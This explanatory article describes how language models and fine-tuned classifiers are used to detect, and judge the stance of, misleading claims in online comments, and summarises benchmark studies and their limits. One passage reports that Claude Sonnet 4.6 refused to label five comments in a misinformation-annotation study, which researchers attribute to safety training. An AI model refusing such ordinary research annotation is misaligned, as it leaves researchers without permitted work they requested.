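# Using language models to detect misleading and harmful claims in online comments

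## What makes a comment misleading or harmful, and how does a language model judge it?

Automated comment moderation uses software to decide which comments on a website or app break its rules, call for a correction or need a person's attention. Platforms, news publishers and researchers now use large language models for part of this work. These are programs that are trained on very large amounts of text and can follow written instructions. Software has scored comments for insults and threats for about a decade. False and misleading claims are harder to detect because the wording of a comment rarely settles whether it is true. Judging them depends on facts outside the comment and on how readers are likely to interpret it.

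In this field, a claim is a statement that evidence could support or refute, whether the commenter makes it openly or only implies it. Definitions of misinformation vary. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some authors use the word only for false information shared without intent to harm, while others use it for anything false or misleading. The wider definition suits comments because a moderator can seldom know what a commenter believed. Under that definition, misinformation is any false or misleading content, and disinformation is the part of it that is meant to deceive.

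Researchers often narrow the question further. In *Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation*, Wojtczak, McQuire and colleagues compared four OpenAI models with student raters (raters are people who label comments or posts). The posts had no labels for intent, so the researchers asked only whether the claim was factually wrong. That question is workable for an experiment, but it leaves out much of what moderators worry about.

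### False, misleading, harmful

Suppose three people comment on a local newspaper's story about health services. One writes, "Fun fact, this clinic used to be the town cinema." The clinic used to be a bakery, so the claim is false, but believing it harms no one.

One commenter writes, "Forty people went into the county hospital with flu last winter. Same year they brought in the new jab." Both sentences are accurate, but most readers will conclude that the vaccine made people ill. If thirty-four of the forty were never vaccinated, the evidence points against that conclusion, and the comment is misleading.

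The last commenter writes, "My uncle quit his insulin and drank cinnamon tea for a week. Never felt better." This may be an honest account of how the uncle felt, and no moderator could check it, but a reader with diabetes who copies him could die.

Whether a claim is false, whether a comment misleads and whether it could cause harm are separate questions, and answering one does not answer the others. *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) uses "misleading" for factually correct content whose implied meaning is false or unsupported. For example, it follows logically from "Tariffs for France will go up 10%" that tariffs will go up for France or some other European countries. But anyone who reads the second statement will think other countries may be affected, which the first does not support.

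Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, a framework and dataset for studying misleading public statements, defines misleadingness as the gap between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence warrants, whether or not its individual statements are true. One of Yi's examples is a post with accurate figures for changes in American poverty under Presidents Trump and Biden. The post invites readers to credit one president and blame the other, and leaves out the pandemic, the temporary relief programmes and the choice of poverty measure. Yi also sorted 2,052 messages by how they misled:

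| How the message misled | Share |
|---|---|
| Inference the evidence does not support | 24.8% |
| Exaggeration or distorted numbers | 22.8% |
| Omission or selective presentation | 17.6% |
| Fabrication or alteration | 16.1% |
| Real content in the wrong context | 11.2% |
| Words or acts credited to the wrong source | 7.5% |

These were mostly statements by politicians and widely shared posts that had already drawn a fact-checker's attention, so the proportions may differ for ordinary comments. Even among these, only about one message in six was completely made up.

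True but misleading stories can also have a larger total effect than false ones. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* describes a study in *Science* by researchers at MIT and the University of Pennsylvania. They measured how 130 headlines changed people's intention to get vaccinated, then used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 vaccine-related links on Facebook in early 2021. Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false did more damage per view, but far more people saw unflagged stories that implied vaccines were dangerous. The researchers estimated that these unflagged stories lowered vaccination intentions by 2.28 percentage points per user, compared with 0.05 for the flagged ones. These figures are predictions about intentions, not counts of missed vaccinations, but the estimated effect of the unflagged stories is about forty-six times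 larger, so it would probably still be the larger one even if the estimates were well off.

Platforms act most firmly on claims that could cause harm. Under its *Misinformation* policy, which covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads, Meta removes false claims only where they are likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm or to interfere with political processes such as voting. Meta says it doesn't ban misinformation outright because it lacks perfect access to the truth and could not enforce such a rule. It also accepts that people exaggerate, joke and misremember. The policy can treat nearly identical claims differently. For example, users may not write that the polio vaccine does nothing to prevent polio, but they may write that the flu vaccine does nothing to prevent flu. TikTok applies its advertising rules on misinformation to content that could do harm "regardless of intent".

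### Why comments are harder than articles

An article usually names its subject, states its claims and gives some source for them, but a comment may be only a few words long. A reader can't understand "Yeah, just like Mill Street" without the comment above it, which may show that it is a serious accusation. Commenters also joke, quote people they disagree with, and mix factual claims and opinions in the same sentence.

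Comments that point to evidence tend to do so vaguely. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (Struß, Schellhammer and colleagues, 2026), which describes an annual competition for fact-checking software, gives the example of a post that reads "Stanford study shows that vaccines don't work", with no link, title or author. One task in the competition is to work out which scientific paper such a post refers to.

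In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) collected 65,173 Reddit comments on three claims that the American fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had rated false or mostly false. They sorted 900 of these by stance: whether a comment spreads the claim, disputes it, or does neither. People who dispute a claim tend to show it, for example by citing a source or flatly contradicting the claim, while people who believe it often take it for granted and respond with anger or a joke that only works if it is true. Two raters agreed on 83% of the comments, and their disagreements were mostly about whether a comment addressed the claim at all. They rarely disagreed about whether a comment spread or disputed the claim, and most of those cases were due to sarcasm. Both raters read each comment without its thread, however, so they had to label replies without seeing the earlier comments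 that some depended on for their meaning.

### One comment, step by step

Fact-checking software usually works as a pipeline, a series of steps in which each uses the result of the one before. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021) brought earlier research into one framework of four stages: detecting claims, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and producing a justification. Moderating a comment takes a few more. Take an invented reply under a news story about a flu vaccination day at a primary school:

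"Oh good, the jab that put 40 people in the county hospital. Hard pass."

The system first has to find the claim. "Hard pass" is a decision and "Oh good" is sarcasm, so neither can be true or false. The rest contains a claim, though a reader needs the news story to know that "the jab" is the flu vaccine. Written out in full, it makes two claims, that forty people went into the county hospital and that the flu vaccine put them there. A language model can do this rewriting. Chan and colleagues propose also having the model list the conclusions readers are likely to draw, so that the system can check those too. They have not tested the idea, and they warn that a model may invent conclusions no reader would reach.

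The next step is to decide whether the claim is worth checking. Li, Panchendrarajan and Zubiaga (2026), in *ContextClaim*, explain that this filter comes early because searching for evidence and weighing it take too many resources to do for every claim. A claim has to be checkable in principle and important enough to check. According to *Towards Explainable Fact Checking* (2021), importance is subjective, and raters typically pick out only sentences that people would be unlikely to believe without verification. *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024) adds that the criteria vary with the topic and the audience. A claim that a vaccine put forty people in hospital, posted where parents are deciding about their children, is worth checking by any of these criteria.

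Before starting a new check, the system compares the claim with claims that fact-checkers have already examined. False claims often come back in new wording, and a match makes a new check unnecessary. A rumour about one county hospital will probably have no match.

So the system has to gather evidence. *ClaimCheck* (2025) is a fact-checking system built on a small language model. The model turns the claim into search queries, collects articles, summarises what they contain about the claim, and searches again if something is missing. For the invented comment, the useful evidence would be the hospital's own figures: forty flu admissions, thirty-four of them people who had not had the vaccine.

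The next step is a verdict on whether the claim is true, false, mixed or undecidable on the evidence. The comment gives the right number but the wrong cause. Forty people did go into hospital, but they had flu, and most of them were unvaccinated. A system that checked only the number would have passed the comment as accurate.

The verdict applies only to the claim, so the system still has to determine the comment's stance toward it. This commenter spreads the claim. Another user might reply, "People keep saying the jab put 40 people in hospital. It was the flu." The two comments share most of their words, so software that matches words will flag both, meaning it will decide that each one breaks a rule or needs review. Flagging the second would punish the person correcting the claim. A system can also take these steps in a different order. When a claim is already well known, it can take less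 work to read the stance first and skip the search.

The last step is to choose an action. Meta's *Our approach to misinformation* (2025) groups the options into removing the content, reducing how many people see it, and informing readers by adding context. In the United States the context comes from Community Notes, short corrections that users write and rate, and in many other countries it comes from professional fact-checkers. A publisher can also reply to the comment or send it to a moderator. Meta says it removes claims that vaccines are harmful, so Facebook might delete the invented comment. A local newspaper might do better to reply with the hospital's figures.

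Few studies cover the whole fact-checking process. *Show Me the Work* (2025) reports a content analysis of research papers on automated fact-checking. Of the papers that aimed to automate the process, only 31% included any method for retrieving evidence, and 81% relied solely on classifying claims as true or false. Newer work covers more of the process. In *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026), a single language model splits the claim, finds the evidence and gives the verdict.

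### From toxicity scores to prompted models

Perspective API, the best-known forerunner of these systems, scored each comment alone, without considering the thread or who wrote it. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 as a free service that gave each comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw called a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to drive people out of a discussion. Early versions rated the sentence "I am a gay man" as toxic. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that the *New York Times* and Vox Media built it into their comment systems.

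Toxicity also has little to do with truth. The cinnamon-tea comment is friendly throughout, so a toxicity score does not indicate how dangerous it is.

Perspective will close after 31 December 2026 because AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has fallen, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. On the support forum of Discourse, a program for running online communities, people who ask what to use instead are advised to switch to a general language model. Hartmann and colleagues point to another kind of successor, the "guard" models Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which take the rule to enforce as written text along with the comment. They see a drawback in this, since whoever writes the prompt now decides what counts as a violation, and few people keep careful track of changes to a prompt.

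Moderators today choose mainly between two tools. One is the fine-tuned classifier, usually a small model that has already learned general patterns of language and is then trained on labelled examples of one task. Lee and colleagues trained two of these, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, on 240 labelled comments per topic and tested them on another 60, rotating the comments over five rounds so that every comment was used for testing. People have to label the examples, and probably have to label new ones when the subject changes, but the classifier costs little to run on millions of comments. Its training data contains only comments and their labels, with no description of what the labels mean, so it can learn only what the examples show.

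A language model can also judge comments from instructions alone, without being trained on examples of the task. This is called zero-shot use. Lee and colleagues told their models to act as "a careful annotator", gave them the comment with three possible labels ("spreads misinformation", "corrects misinformation" and "provides neutral or unrelated commentary"), and asked for one label only. Other researchers add a few worked examples to the prompt, or ask the model to reason before it answers. An operator can change such a system in an afternoon by rewriting a sentence, but each comment costs more to process than it would with a model trained for the task.

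On its own, a prompted model has only the comment and what it learned in training, which will not include details such as last winter's admissions at one county hospital. Retrieval can supply missing facts by fetching documents for the model to read before it answers. It requires a search engine or a collection of trustworthy documents, takes longer, and helps only if somebody has published the relevant facts.

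### Measuring how well it works

Researchers test these systems by comparing their flags with labels they take to be correct. Suppose a system reads 1,000 comments, 100 of which spread a false claim.

| | Spreads a false claim | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged comments that the system was right to flag, here 80 of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of comments needing a flag that the system flagged, here 80 of 100, or 0.80. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.73, and it drops sharply if either one is low. The same formula gives 0.97 for the comments that do not spread a false claim. Macro-F1 averages F1 over all classes with equal weight, which gives 0.85 here.

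Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 94% in this example, but a system that never flagged anything would reach 90%. That system's macro-F1 would be only 0.47, which is why researchers prefer macro-F1 when one class is rare.

A single score can still hide large differences in how well a model judges true and false claims. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) tests GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, on 2,159 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The macro-F1 was 0.698, but F1 works out at about 0.94 for the false and mostly false claims and 0.46 for the true and mostly true ones. The model caught 92% of the first group but recognised only 52% of the second, marking the rest as misleading.

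The proportion of misinformation in the test set matters just as much. In the study by Wojtczak and colleagues, 88% of the posts were misinformation. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, reached an F1 of 78.3%, and the student raters reached 81%. Labeling every post as misinformation would have scored about 94%. The base rate, the share of all comments that are misleading or harmful, is usually far lower on a live platform, which lowers precision.

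There is also a trade-off between precision and recall. *What's Left Unsaid?* (2026) tested models on news previews (a headline with a picture) that mislead by leaving something out. Ordinary models missed many of them. Models that reason at length before answering caught more, but their precision dropped sharply because they also treated harmless discrepancies as deception. Which error is worse depends on what happens to a flagged comment. A false alarm does little harm if a moderator reads the comment next, but much more if the system deletes it.

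### Where the "correct" labels come from

These scores all measure agreement with an earlier judgement, which for the truth of claims is most often a fact-checking organisation's. PolitiFact rates claims on a six-step scale, and *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) describes its ratings as a routine benchmark in the literature. Fact-checkers do not share one scale, though. Yi found 24,869 different rating labels in a database of 260,863 fact-check records from 1,007 organisations. Fact-checkers also seldom check ordinary true remarks, and only 63 of the 2,216 messages in Yi's dataset turned out not to be misleading.

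Human raters label each comment's stance, following instructions that settle many cases in advance. One of the claims Lee and colleagues studied was that Donald Trump told Americans to drink or inject bleach against COVID-19. Under their guidelines, raters counted ridicule and political humour about it as belief, because a joke can pass a claim along. Another team could reasonably label the same jokes "other", and a model that did so would be marked wrong here even if it had understood the comments.

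Language models now help to make the labels too. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out likely examples before people labelled them, then checked whether this had biased the sample towards comments that are easy for models to classify, and found only a negligible effect. In Yi's study, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the evidence and a model proposed the first labels, which people checked and corrected. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, then tried to reproduce the labels from the claim and a short description of its context, without the evidence. They were good at working out what readers would conclude, with 84 to 97% of their answers fully matching the reference. They were much worse at naming how a message misled, with a best macro-F1 of 0.52 from Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model since replaced by a newer version. GPT-5.6 Sol was the best at judging emotional tone and intent, though its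 part in preparing the labels may have helped.

Raters also disagree with one another, most of all about what a comment implies and how readers will take it, and a single "correct" label hides that disagreement.

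## Can language models tell which comments spread a false claim?

Once fact-checkers have rated a claim false, a moderator still needs to know whether each comment spreads the claim, corrects it or does neither. Language models classify this stance moderately well. They recognise corrections more reliably than expressions of belief, and they seem to do better when they are given the claim and the thread as well as the comment.

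### The RumourEval competitions

Researchers call this task stance detection. In early versions, a model had to decide whether a tweet was for or against a person or topic, such as Hillary Clinton or climate change. In 2017, Derczynski, Bontcheva and colleagues launched RumourEval, a competition that applied the idea to rumours (*SemEval-2017 Task 8*). They gathered Twitter threads that began with an unconfirmed report during a breaking news event, and crowd workers labelled each reply as supporting the rumour, denying it, querying it by asking for evidence, or commenting without helping to settle whether it was true. One thread began with a report of ISIS flags at the siege of a Sydney café. The reply "not ISIS flags" counted as a denial, and a reply asking how the writer knew counted as a query.

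Crowd workers agreed on the label for only 62% of the replies. Most replies were labeled "comment", so a program that gave every reply that label would have been right 74.1% of the time. The best of the eight competing systems was right 78.4% of the time.

Scarton, Silva and Bontcheva (2020), in *Measuring What Counts*, re-scored the systems from the 2017 and 2019 competitions and found that both accuracy and macro-F1 had rewarded systems that heavily favoured the largest class. They proposed measures that give more credit for recognising support and denial, the two classes most useful for judging whether a rumour is true. *Rumour Evaluation with Very Large Language Models* (2024), which tested large models on the task using only instructions, criticises the rule that each reply gets a single label. A reply like "Says who? That photo is years old" is both a query and a denial.

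### Nine models on 900 Reddit comments

Lee and colleagues tested this skill most directly, using comments about three known false claims. One was the claim about Donald Trump and bleach. The others were that one billionaire couple owns almost all the water in California and that tattoos on Kilmar García's knuckles prove he belonged to the gang MS-13. The tattoo claim rests on an image to which somebody had added the letters "MS13". For each claim, they selected 100 comments that spread it, 100 that correct it and 100 that do neither. They counted a comment as spreading a claim if it supported the claim, passed it on or treated it as credible.

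Seven of the nine models worked zero-shot. One was BART-MNLI, an older and smaller model that estimates how well each label follows from the text. Three were Meta's Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. The other three were commercial models: Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Google's Gemini Flash Lite 2.5. The remaining two of the nine were the fine-tuned classifiers, DistilBERT and RoBERTa.

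In the first round, the zero-shot models chose from the same three general labels for every claim. The label "spreads misinformation" stood for belief. The table gives the F1 score for each class.

| Model | Belief | Correction | Neither | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| DistilBERT (fine-tuned) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
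| Gemini Flash Lite 2.5 | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Llama, 3 billion | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| BART-MNLI | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.45 | 0.33 |

RoBERTa beat the best zero-shot model, Haiku, by 0.12 overall. The gap was clear for the water and bleach claims, but for the tattoo claim it was 0.07, which could be chance. RoBERTa's lead was largest on belief. The smallest Llama came close on belief, but only by doing very badly on the comments that do neither. No zero-shot model with a reasonable balance across the classes scored above 0.34 on belief.

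Sonnet scored half as much as Haiku on belief, even though it is the more capable model. It also refused to label five of the 900 comments, so Lee and colleagues gave those to an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. They attribute both the low score and the refusals to safety training, which they think makes Sonnet reluctant to label a comment as spreading misinformation without strong evidence. Safety training may be part of the reason, but five refusals are far too few to explain a failure across 300 comments, and the study did not test the effect of safety training directly.

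### What the labels asked for

In the second round, the zero-shot models chose among six labels written for each claim. For the water claim, these were "outrage", "endorse", "fact-check", "scepticism", "meta" and "off-topic". Lee and colleagues then converted the answers back to the three classes, counting both "outrage" and "endorse" as belief. Measured by macro-F1, Sonnet went from one of the weakest zero-shot models to the strongest on all three claims.

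| | Water | Bleach | Tattoos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, general labels | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, labels for each claim | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| RoBERTa | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The new wording did not help everywhere. Sonnet's gain on the bleach claim was small enough to be due to chance. On the same claim, Haiku's score fell from 0.48 to 0.40 and Gemini's from 0.53 to 0.43. The largest Llama almost stopped detecting belief in the water comments, scoring 0.09 on that class.

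Still, Lee and colleagues' best zero-shot score of 0.50 applies only to the general labels. In the second round, with labels written for each claim, Sonnet averages 0.57, so RoBERTa's lead shrinks from 0.12 to about 0.05. On belief, where the fine-tuned models seemed furthest ahead, the three commercial models average between 0.55 and 0.57 across the claims, slightly above RoBERTa's 0.52. This comparison is rough because RoBERTa's figure pools the three claims before scoring. RoBERTa's remaining advantage is in the other two classes. However, the researchers wrote the new labels after reading the comments they tested the models on, which gave those labels an advantage.

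Wording mattered so much partly because the prompts contained the labels and the comment, but not the claim or the thread. Under the guidelines for the water claim, raters counted outrage at billionaires and calls for action as belief. Someone who knows the thread could tell that the writer of an invented comment such as "Boycott everything they sell" accepts the story. A model given only those four words has no reason to choose "spreads misinformation", because the comment makes no factual claim and "outrage" describes it well enough. RoBERTa learned the raters' habits, and the subjects they cared about, from hundreds of labelled comments, while the zero-shot models had no labelled examples to learn from.

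GPT-4o helped pick the candidate comments, which could have biased the test. As evidence that it caused little bias, the researchers report that BART-MNLI was about as confident on the chosen comments as on randomly drawn ones (0.62 against 0.60), and that six or more of the seven zero-shot models agreed on only a quarter of the chosen comments. Neither check can show whether GPT-4o passed over comments whose belief it failed to recognise. If it did, the belief comments in the test are more obvious than those on Reddit. The researchers also chose to make the classes equal in size. Nobody knows how common each class is among the 65,173 comments they collected, so the scores can't be turned into an error rate for a real thread.

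### Why belief is harder to detect than correction

Lee and colleagues attribute the gap between belief and correction scores to people correcting claims openly but often leaving belief unstated. Even RoBERTa scored 0.19 lower on belief than on correction, and its belief score varied widely depending on which comments it was trained on.

In *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?* (Li and Scarton, 2023), two raters read replies from RumourEval 2019 without the tweet that started the thread, and judged whether they needed that tweet to tell each reply's stance. They could do without it for 72% of the denials but only 13% of the replies that supported the rumour. "This is false" is clearly a denial under any post, but a reader can tell that "How awful" supports a rumour about a crash only by knowing that the post above reported one. Derczynski and colleagues noted in 2017 that many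 of the replies labelled as comments imply support, since a reader who doubted the rumour would often have objected.

Li and Scarton gave BERTweet, a small model trained on tweets, the original tweet along with each reply, and it scored slightly worse overall than a version that saw only the reply. They then replaced the original tweet with a blank. For replies that the model had called denials, queries or comments, at least 69% of its answers stayed the same, even among replies that make no sense without the tweet. The model had learned to look for words like "fake" and was mostly ignoring the rumour.

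Newer models make better use of context. *Angry but Accurate* (Choi, 2026) tested a model that reads a false COVID-19 claim and a tweet together and decides whether the tweet supports the claim, opposes it or does neither. The model scored 0.78 on support and 0.75 on opposition, so belief was no harder to detect than correction. *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-5.6 the target and the earlier messages in Chinese conversations. It scored 0.83 on messages in favour of the target, 0.79 on messages against it and 0.59 on neutral ones. These tests differ from the Reddit study in much more than context. For example, a tweet that stands alone has to state its claim, and the Chinese conversations were not about misinformation. But the results suggest that much of the difficulty in detecting belief comes from judging comments in isolation, which a platform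 can fix because it has the thread.

Anger doesn't help to identify whether a commenter believes a claim. Choi applied the model to tweets from 2020 and 2021, found by searching for words from 15,374 false claims, and it classed 195,922 as supporting a claim and 68,815 as opposing one. The opposing tweets were on average slightly angrier, sadder and more disgusted. The best classifier using only emotion, toxicity and other surface features of the tweets and accounts was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Lee and colleagues' guidelines treat outrage as a sign of belief, which may be right for a story about greedy billionaires. But a classifier that learned this rule would tend to flag people correcting false claims if it were applied to arguments about vaccines.

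Questions cause errors too. *LLM-Enhanced Multiple Instance Learning for Joint Rumor and Stance Detection* (2025) examines a case in which a language model treated people looking for evidence of a false rumour as supporters because they had not denied it. The rumour was about the last distress call from the Germanwings plane that crashed in 2015. *SICI* (2026), an index of what makes stance hard for language models to read, also includes indirect expression, unclear boundaries between labels, and mismatches between a text's feeling and its position.

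It may be unclear whether some comments spread a false claim. In one task at the 2026 SemEval competitions, the series that hosted RumourEval, systems judge whether a Reddit text expresses belief in a conspiracy. According to *UCSC NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 10* (2026), the task's data include over 4,100 texts from more than 190 Reddit communities, of which 35.3% are labeled "yes", 46.6% "no" and 18.1% "can't tell". Many of the "no" texts name actors, victims and harmful deeds, just as conspiracy theories do. One reports that Germany upset other EU countries by securing a disproportionate share of vaccines, but doesn't allege a plot.

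### Claims the model has not met before

Another limit of RoBERTa's lead in the Reddit study is that, in every round of the test, the model had already trained on comments about the same claims. Its score therefore measures how well a small classifier can sort more comments about a rumour after people have labelled a few hundred examples, not how well it would handle a new rumour.

Other research suggests that it would do worse. *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (2025) notes that conventional stance models tend to perform poorly on targets missing from their training data, and introduces the Chinese conversations that Li and colleagues later used. None of the 45 targets in its test set appears in the training set. On the 2,584 test messages, GPT-5.6 reached a macro-F1 of 0.74 and Claude Sonnet 5 reached 0.72, both working from instructions alone. The better of two fine-tuned models,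 a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, reached 0.61. On single English texts, with a mix of familiar and unfamiliar targets, the fine-tuned Qwen scored 0.80, slightly higher than GPT-5.6 at 0.78.

The targets in these tests were ordinary topics and opinions, not debunked claims. All the models that Li and colleagues prompted also did worse when the target was a whole claim than when it was a noun phrase. GPT-5.6 scored 0.78 on noun phrases and 0.71 on whole claims. A moderator looking for a false claim always has the harder task, because the target is a whole claim.

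Prompted models seem to have gained their advantage on new rumours only recently. RumourEval 2019 had systems train on rumours from breaking news, such as a plane crash and a shooting, and tested them on unseen rumours about natural disasters. Li and Scarton's fine-tuned BERTweet scored 0.48 on this test, and a zero-shot Llama-based model from 2023 scored 0.42. The measure gives extra weight to support and denial. On the new rumours, BERTweet still spotted phrases like "fake news" well and still recognised support poorly.

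For a false claim that keeps coming back, such as one about vaccines and autism, it is worth labelling a few hundred comments to train a small classifier, which can then run for years with little compute. For a new rumour, a strong prompted model that can see the claim and the thread is the better choice, at least until somebody has labelled examples. In their Reddit study, Lee and colleagues didn't test intermediate options such as putting worked examples in the prompts or fine-tuning a large language model. Macko (2026), in *mdok-style at SemEval-2026 Task 10*, fine-tuned Qwen3-32B, which has 32 billion parameters, for the conspiracy task. Because the official training data were scarce, Macko added altered copies of the examples, as well as texts that the model had labelled itself.

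Cheaper specialised models are another possibility. Li and colleagues tested Jev, a model built to choose among fixed options, and found that it matched GPT-5.6 on the single English texts at about a fiftieth of the cost. In the Chinese conversations, however, it scored only 0.58, largely because it confused support with opposition 373 times, compared with 35 times for GPT-5.6. This mistake is especially serious in moderation because it can lead to action against the person correcting a false claim.

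### Corrections under posts on X

Researchers also use stance labels to count corrections. In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2026), Zhang, Shi and colleagues studied 2.2 million comments on 1,841 misleading posts that had received a Community Note, to see whether ordinary commenters had corrected the posts first. They counted a comment as fact-checking only if it disputed the post and gave a reason or evidence, so "Fake news!" alone, an insult or "Really?" didn't count.

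They built their detector in two stages, mainly to save money. At the prices in the studies by Lee and Li, a large commercial model costs roughly $1.50 per 1,000 comments, so using one on the full set would have cost more than $3,000. They first compared four language models with eight student raters on 500 comments. Claude 4.5 agreed with the students most often, on 93% of comments, ahead of Gemini 3, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V3.2. Claude then labelled another 50,000 comments, and they used those labels to fine-tune E5, a much smaller model, which classified the full set. It flagged 336,760 comments, or 15.1%.

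By this count, 99.4% of the posts had a fact-checking comment before anyone wrote the first Community Note. The median wait was six minutes for the comment and 9.7 hours for the note.

The validation behind these figures is limited. Zhang and colleagues tested E5 on 100 comments labelled by students, only 15 of which were fact-checking comments. E5 flagged 18 comments, and its reported precision of 0.67 and recall of 0.80 imply that about 12 of those were correct. With so few examples, two or three different answers would change both scores a lot. The students also found the distinction difficult. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.43 when they first labelled these 100 comments and rose to 0.61 on the whole set after they discussed their differences.

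The 99.4% figure is very sensitive to false alarms, because one flagged comment is enough for a post to count. In the test, E5 wrongly flagged about 6 of the 85 other comments, or 7%. If errors fell at random at that rate, a post with 40 comments and no real correction would have a 95% chance of at least one flag. The true rate is probably lower, since E5 flagged only 1.5% of comments on comparison posts that had no note. But even at 1.5%, a post with 200 comments would have the same 95% chance, and the misleading posts averaged about 1,200 comments.

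A single flagged comment does little to separate misleading posts from others. Within two hours, 99.3% of the posts with a displayed note had at least one, but so did 79.4% of the posts for which nobody had written or requested a note. The share of comments that were flagged separates these groups better, at 15.1% for the first and 1.5% for the second. But the share was even higher, at about 20%, for posts whose notes never won enough approval to be displayed. A high share of comments flagged as corrections therefore probably indicates that people dispute a post, which is useful for deciding what to review first, but it doesn't show that a note on the post would win approval.

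Zhang and colleagues also ran a stricter check that counted only comments linking to a fact-checking site. They found 1,734 such comments on 359 posts, and 49.8% came before the first note. This figure is much easier to trust, but it leaves out comments that corrected a post without such a link.

The detector identifies comments that try to correct a claim, even if the correction is false. The researchers give the example of a real violent event where many comments confidently explain why it was staged. E5 would flag those comments as fact-checks.

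### Comments under breast-cancer videos on TikTok

In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) used a model to look for comments containing misinformation rather than comments correcting it. In May 2026 they searched TikTok for breast-cancer topics from 30 new accounts and collected 9,020 results. GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, judged each video from a screenshot with the comments hidden. Separately, it read the comments captured from a video and decided whether they contained a false or unsupported cancer claim that could do harm. Mentioning or correcting such a claim didn't count, so this task too partly tested stance.

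The model found misinformation in the comments of 379 (35.9%) of the 1,056 misleading videos for which the researchers had comment text, compared with 323 (9.7%) of 3,313 other videos.

Jamie and colleagues report a human check of the video labels but not of the comment labels. On 50 videos, the model found 16 of the 19 that human raters considered misleading and wrongly flagged three others. Two larger models each agreed with it on about 92% of a further sample of videos. The model may do worse on short, joking replies than on screenshots, and the Reddit study gives good reason to expect this, so the 35.9% and 9.7% figures are rough estimates.

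The difference between them is so large that it is probably real, but the study's design could exaggerate it in several ways. Each label covers all the comments captured from a video, so videos with more comments captured had more chances of a positive result. The model also received each video's caption, to judge whether the comments agreed with it, and a dubious caption may have made the comments look worse. Five accounts ran each search, and the counts include a video each time it appeared, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Searches for natural or alternative treatments produced 84% of the misleading results, and people who watch videos about herbal cures may well discuss such cures in the comments whatever a particular video contains.

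Jamie and colleagues claim that misleading videos and misleading comments occur together, but not that one causes the other. They recommend this kind of labelling for measuring a platform as a whole and for choosing what people should review, but advise against letting it moderate by itself.

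## Can language models tell whether the claim itself is true?

Recognising that a comment spreads a claim helps a moderator only if somebody knows whether the claim is true. If no fact-checker has rated the claim, a platform may ask the model to judge it. The verdict's accuracy depends heavily on what the model can find. Models working from memory are poor at rating political claims on a fine-grained truth scale. Models do very well when they can find a fact-checker's published verdict, but they are less reliable when a claim is new, obscure or surrounded by false reports.

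### 6,137 claims from PolitiFact

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on claims that PolitiFact checked between 2007 and 2024. They gave the models each claim with the name of the person or source that made it, and asked for one of PolitiFact's six ratings: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false, or "pants on fire" for claims that are both false and ridiculous. The models could also answer that they did not have enough information.

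Some models had only the claim, while others could search the web. In a third set-up, the researchers gave the models summaries from a database of PolitiFact's own articles. The table shows macro-F1 for some of the models on 6,137 claims.

| Model | Claim only | With web search | With the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
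| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.25 | not tested | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 |
| o1 (reasoning model) | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 |

Standard models given only the claim had macro-F1 scores between 0.14 and 0.32. Macro-F1 over six classes is a strict measure, but accuracy was also low. GPT-4o chose PolitiFact's exact rating for 27% of the claims. PolitiFact rated 1,931 of the claims (31%) "false", so a program that always gave that answer would have been more accurate. Reasoning models did little better, with an average gain of 0.06 in the cases where they beat their standard counterparts.

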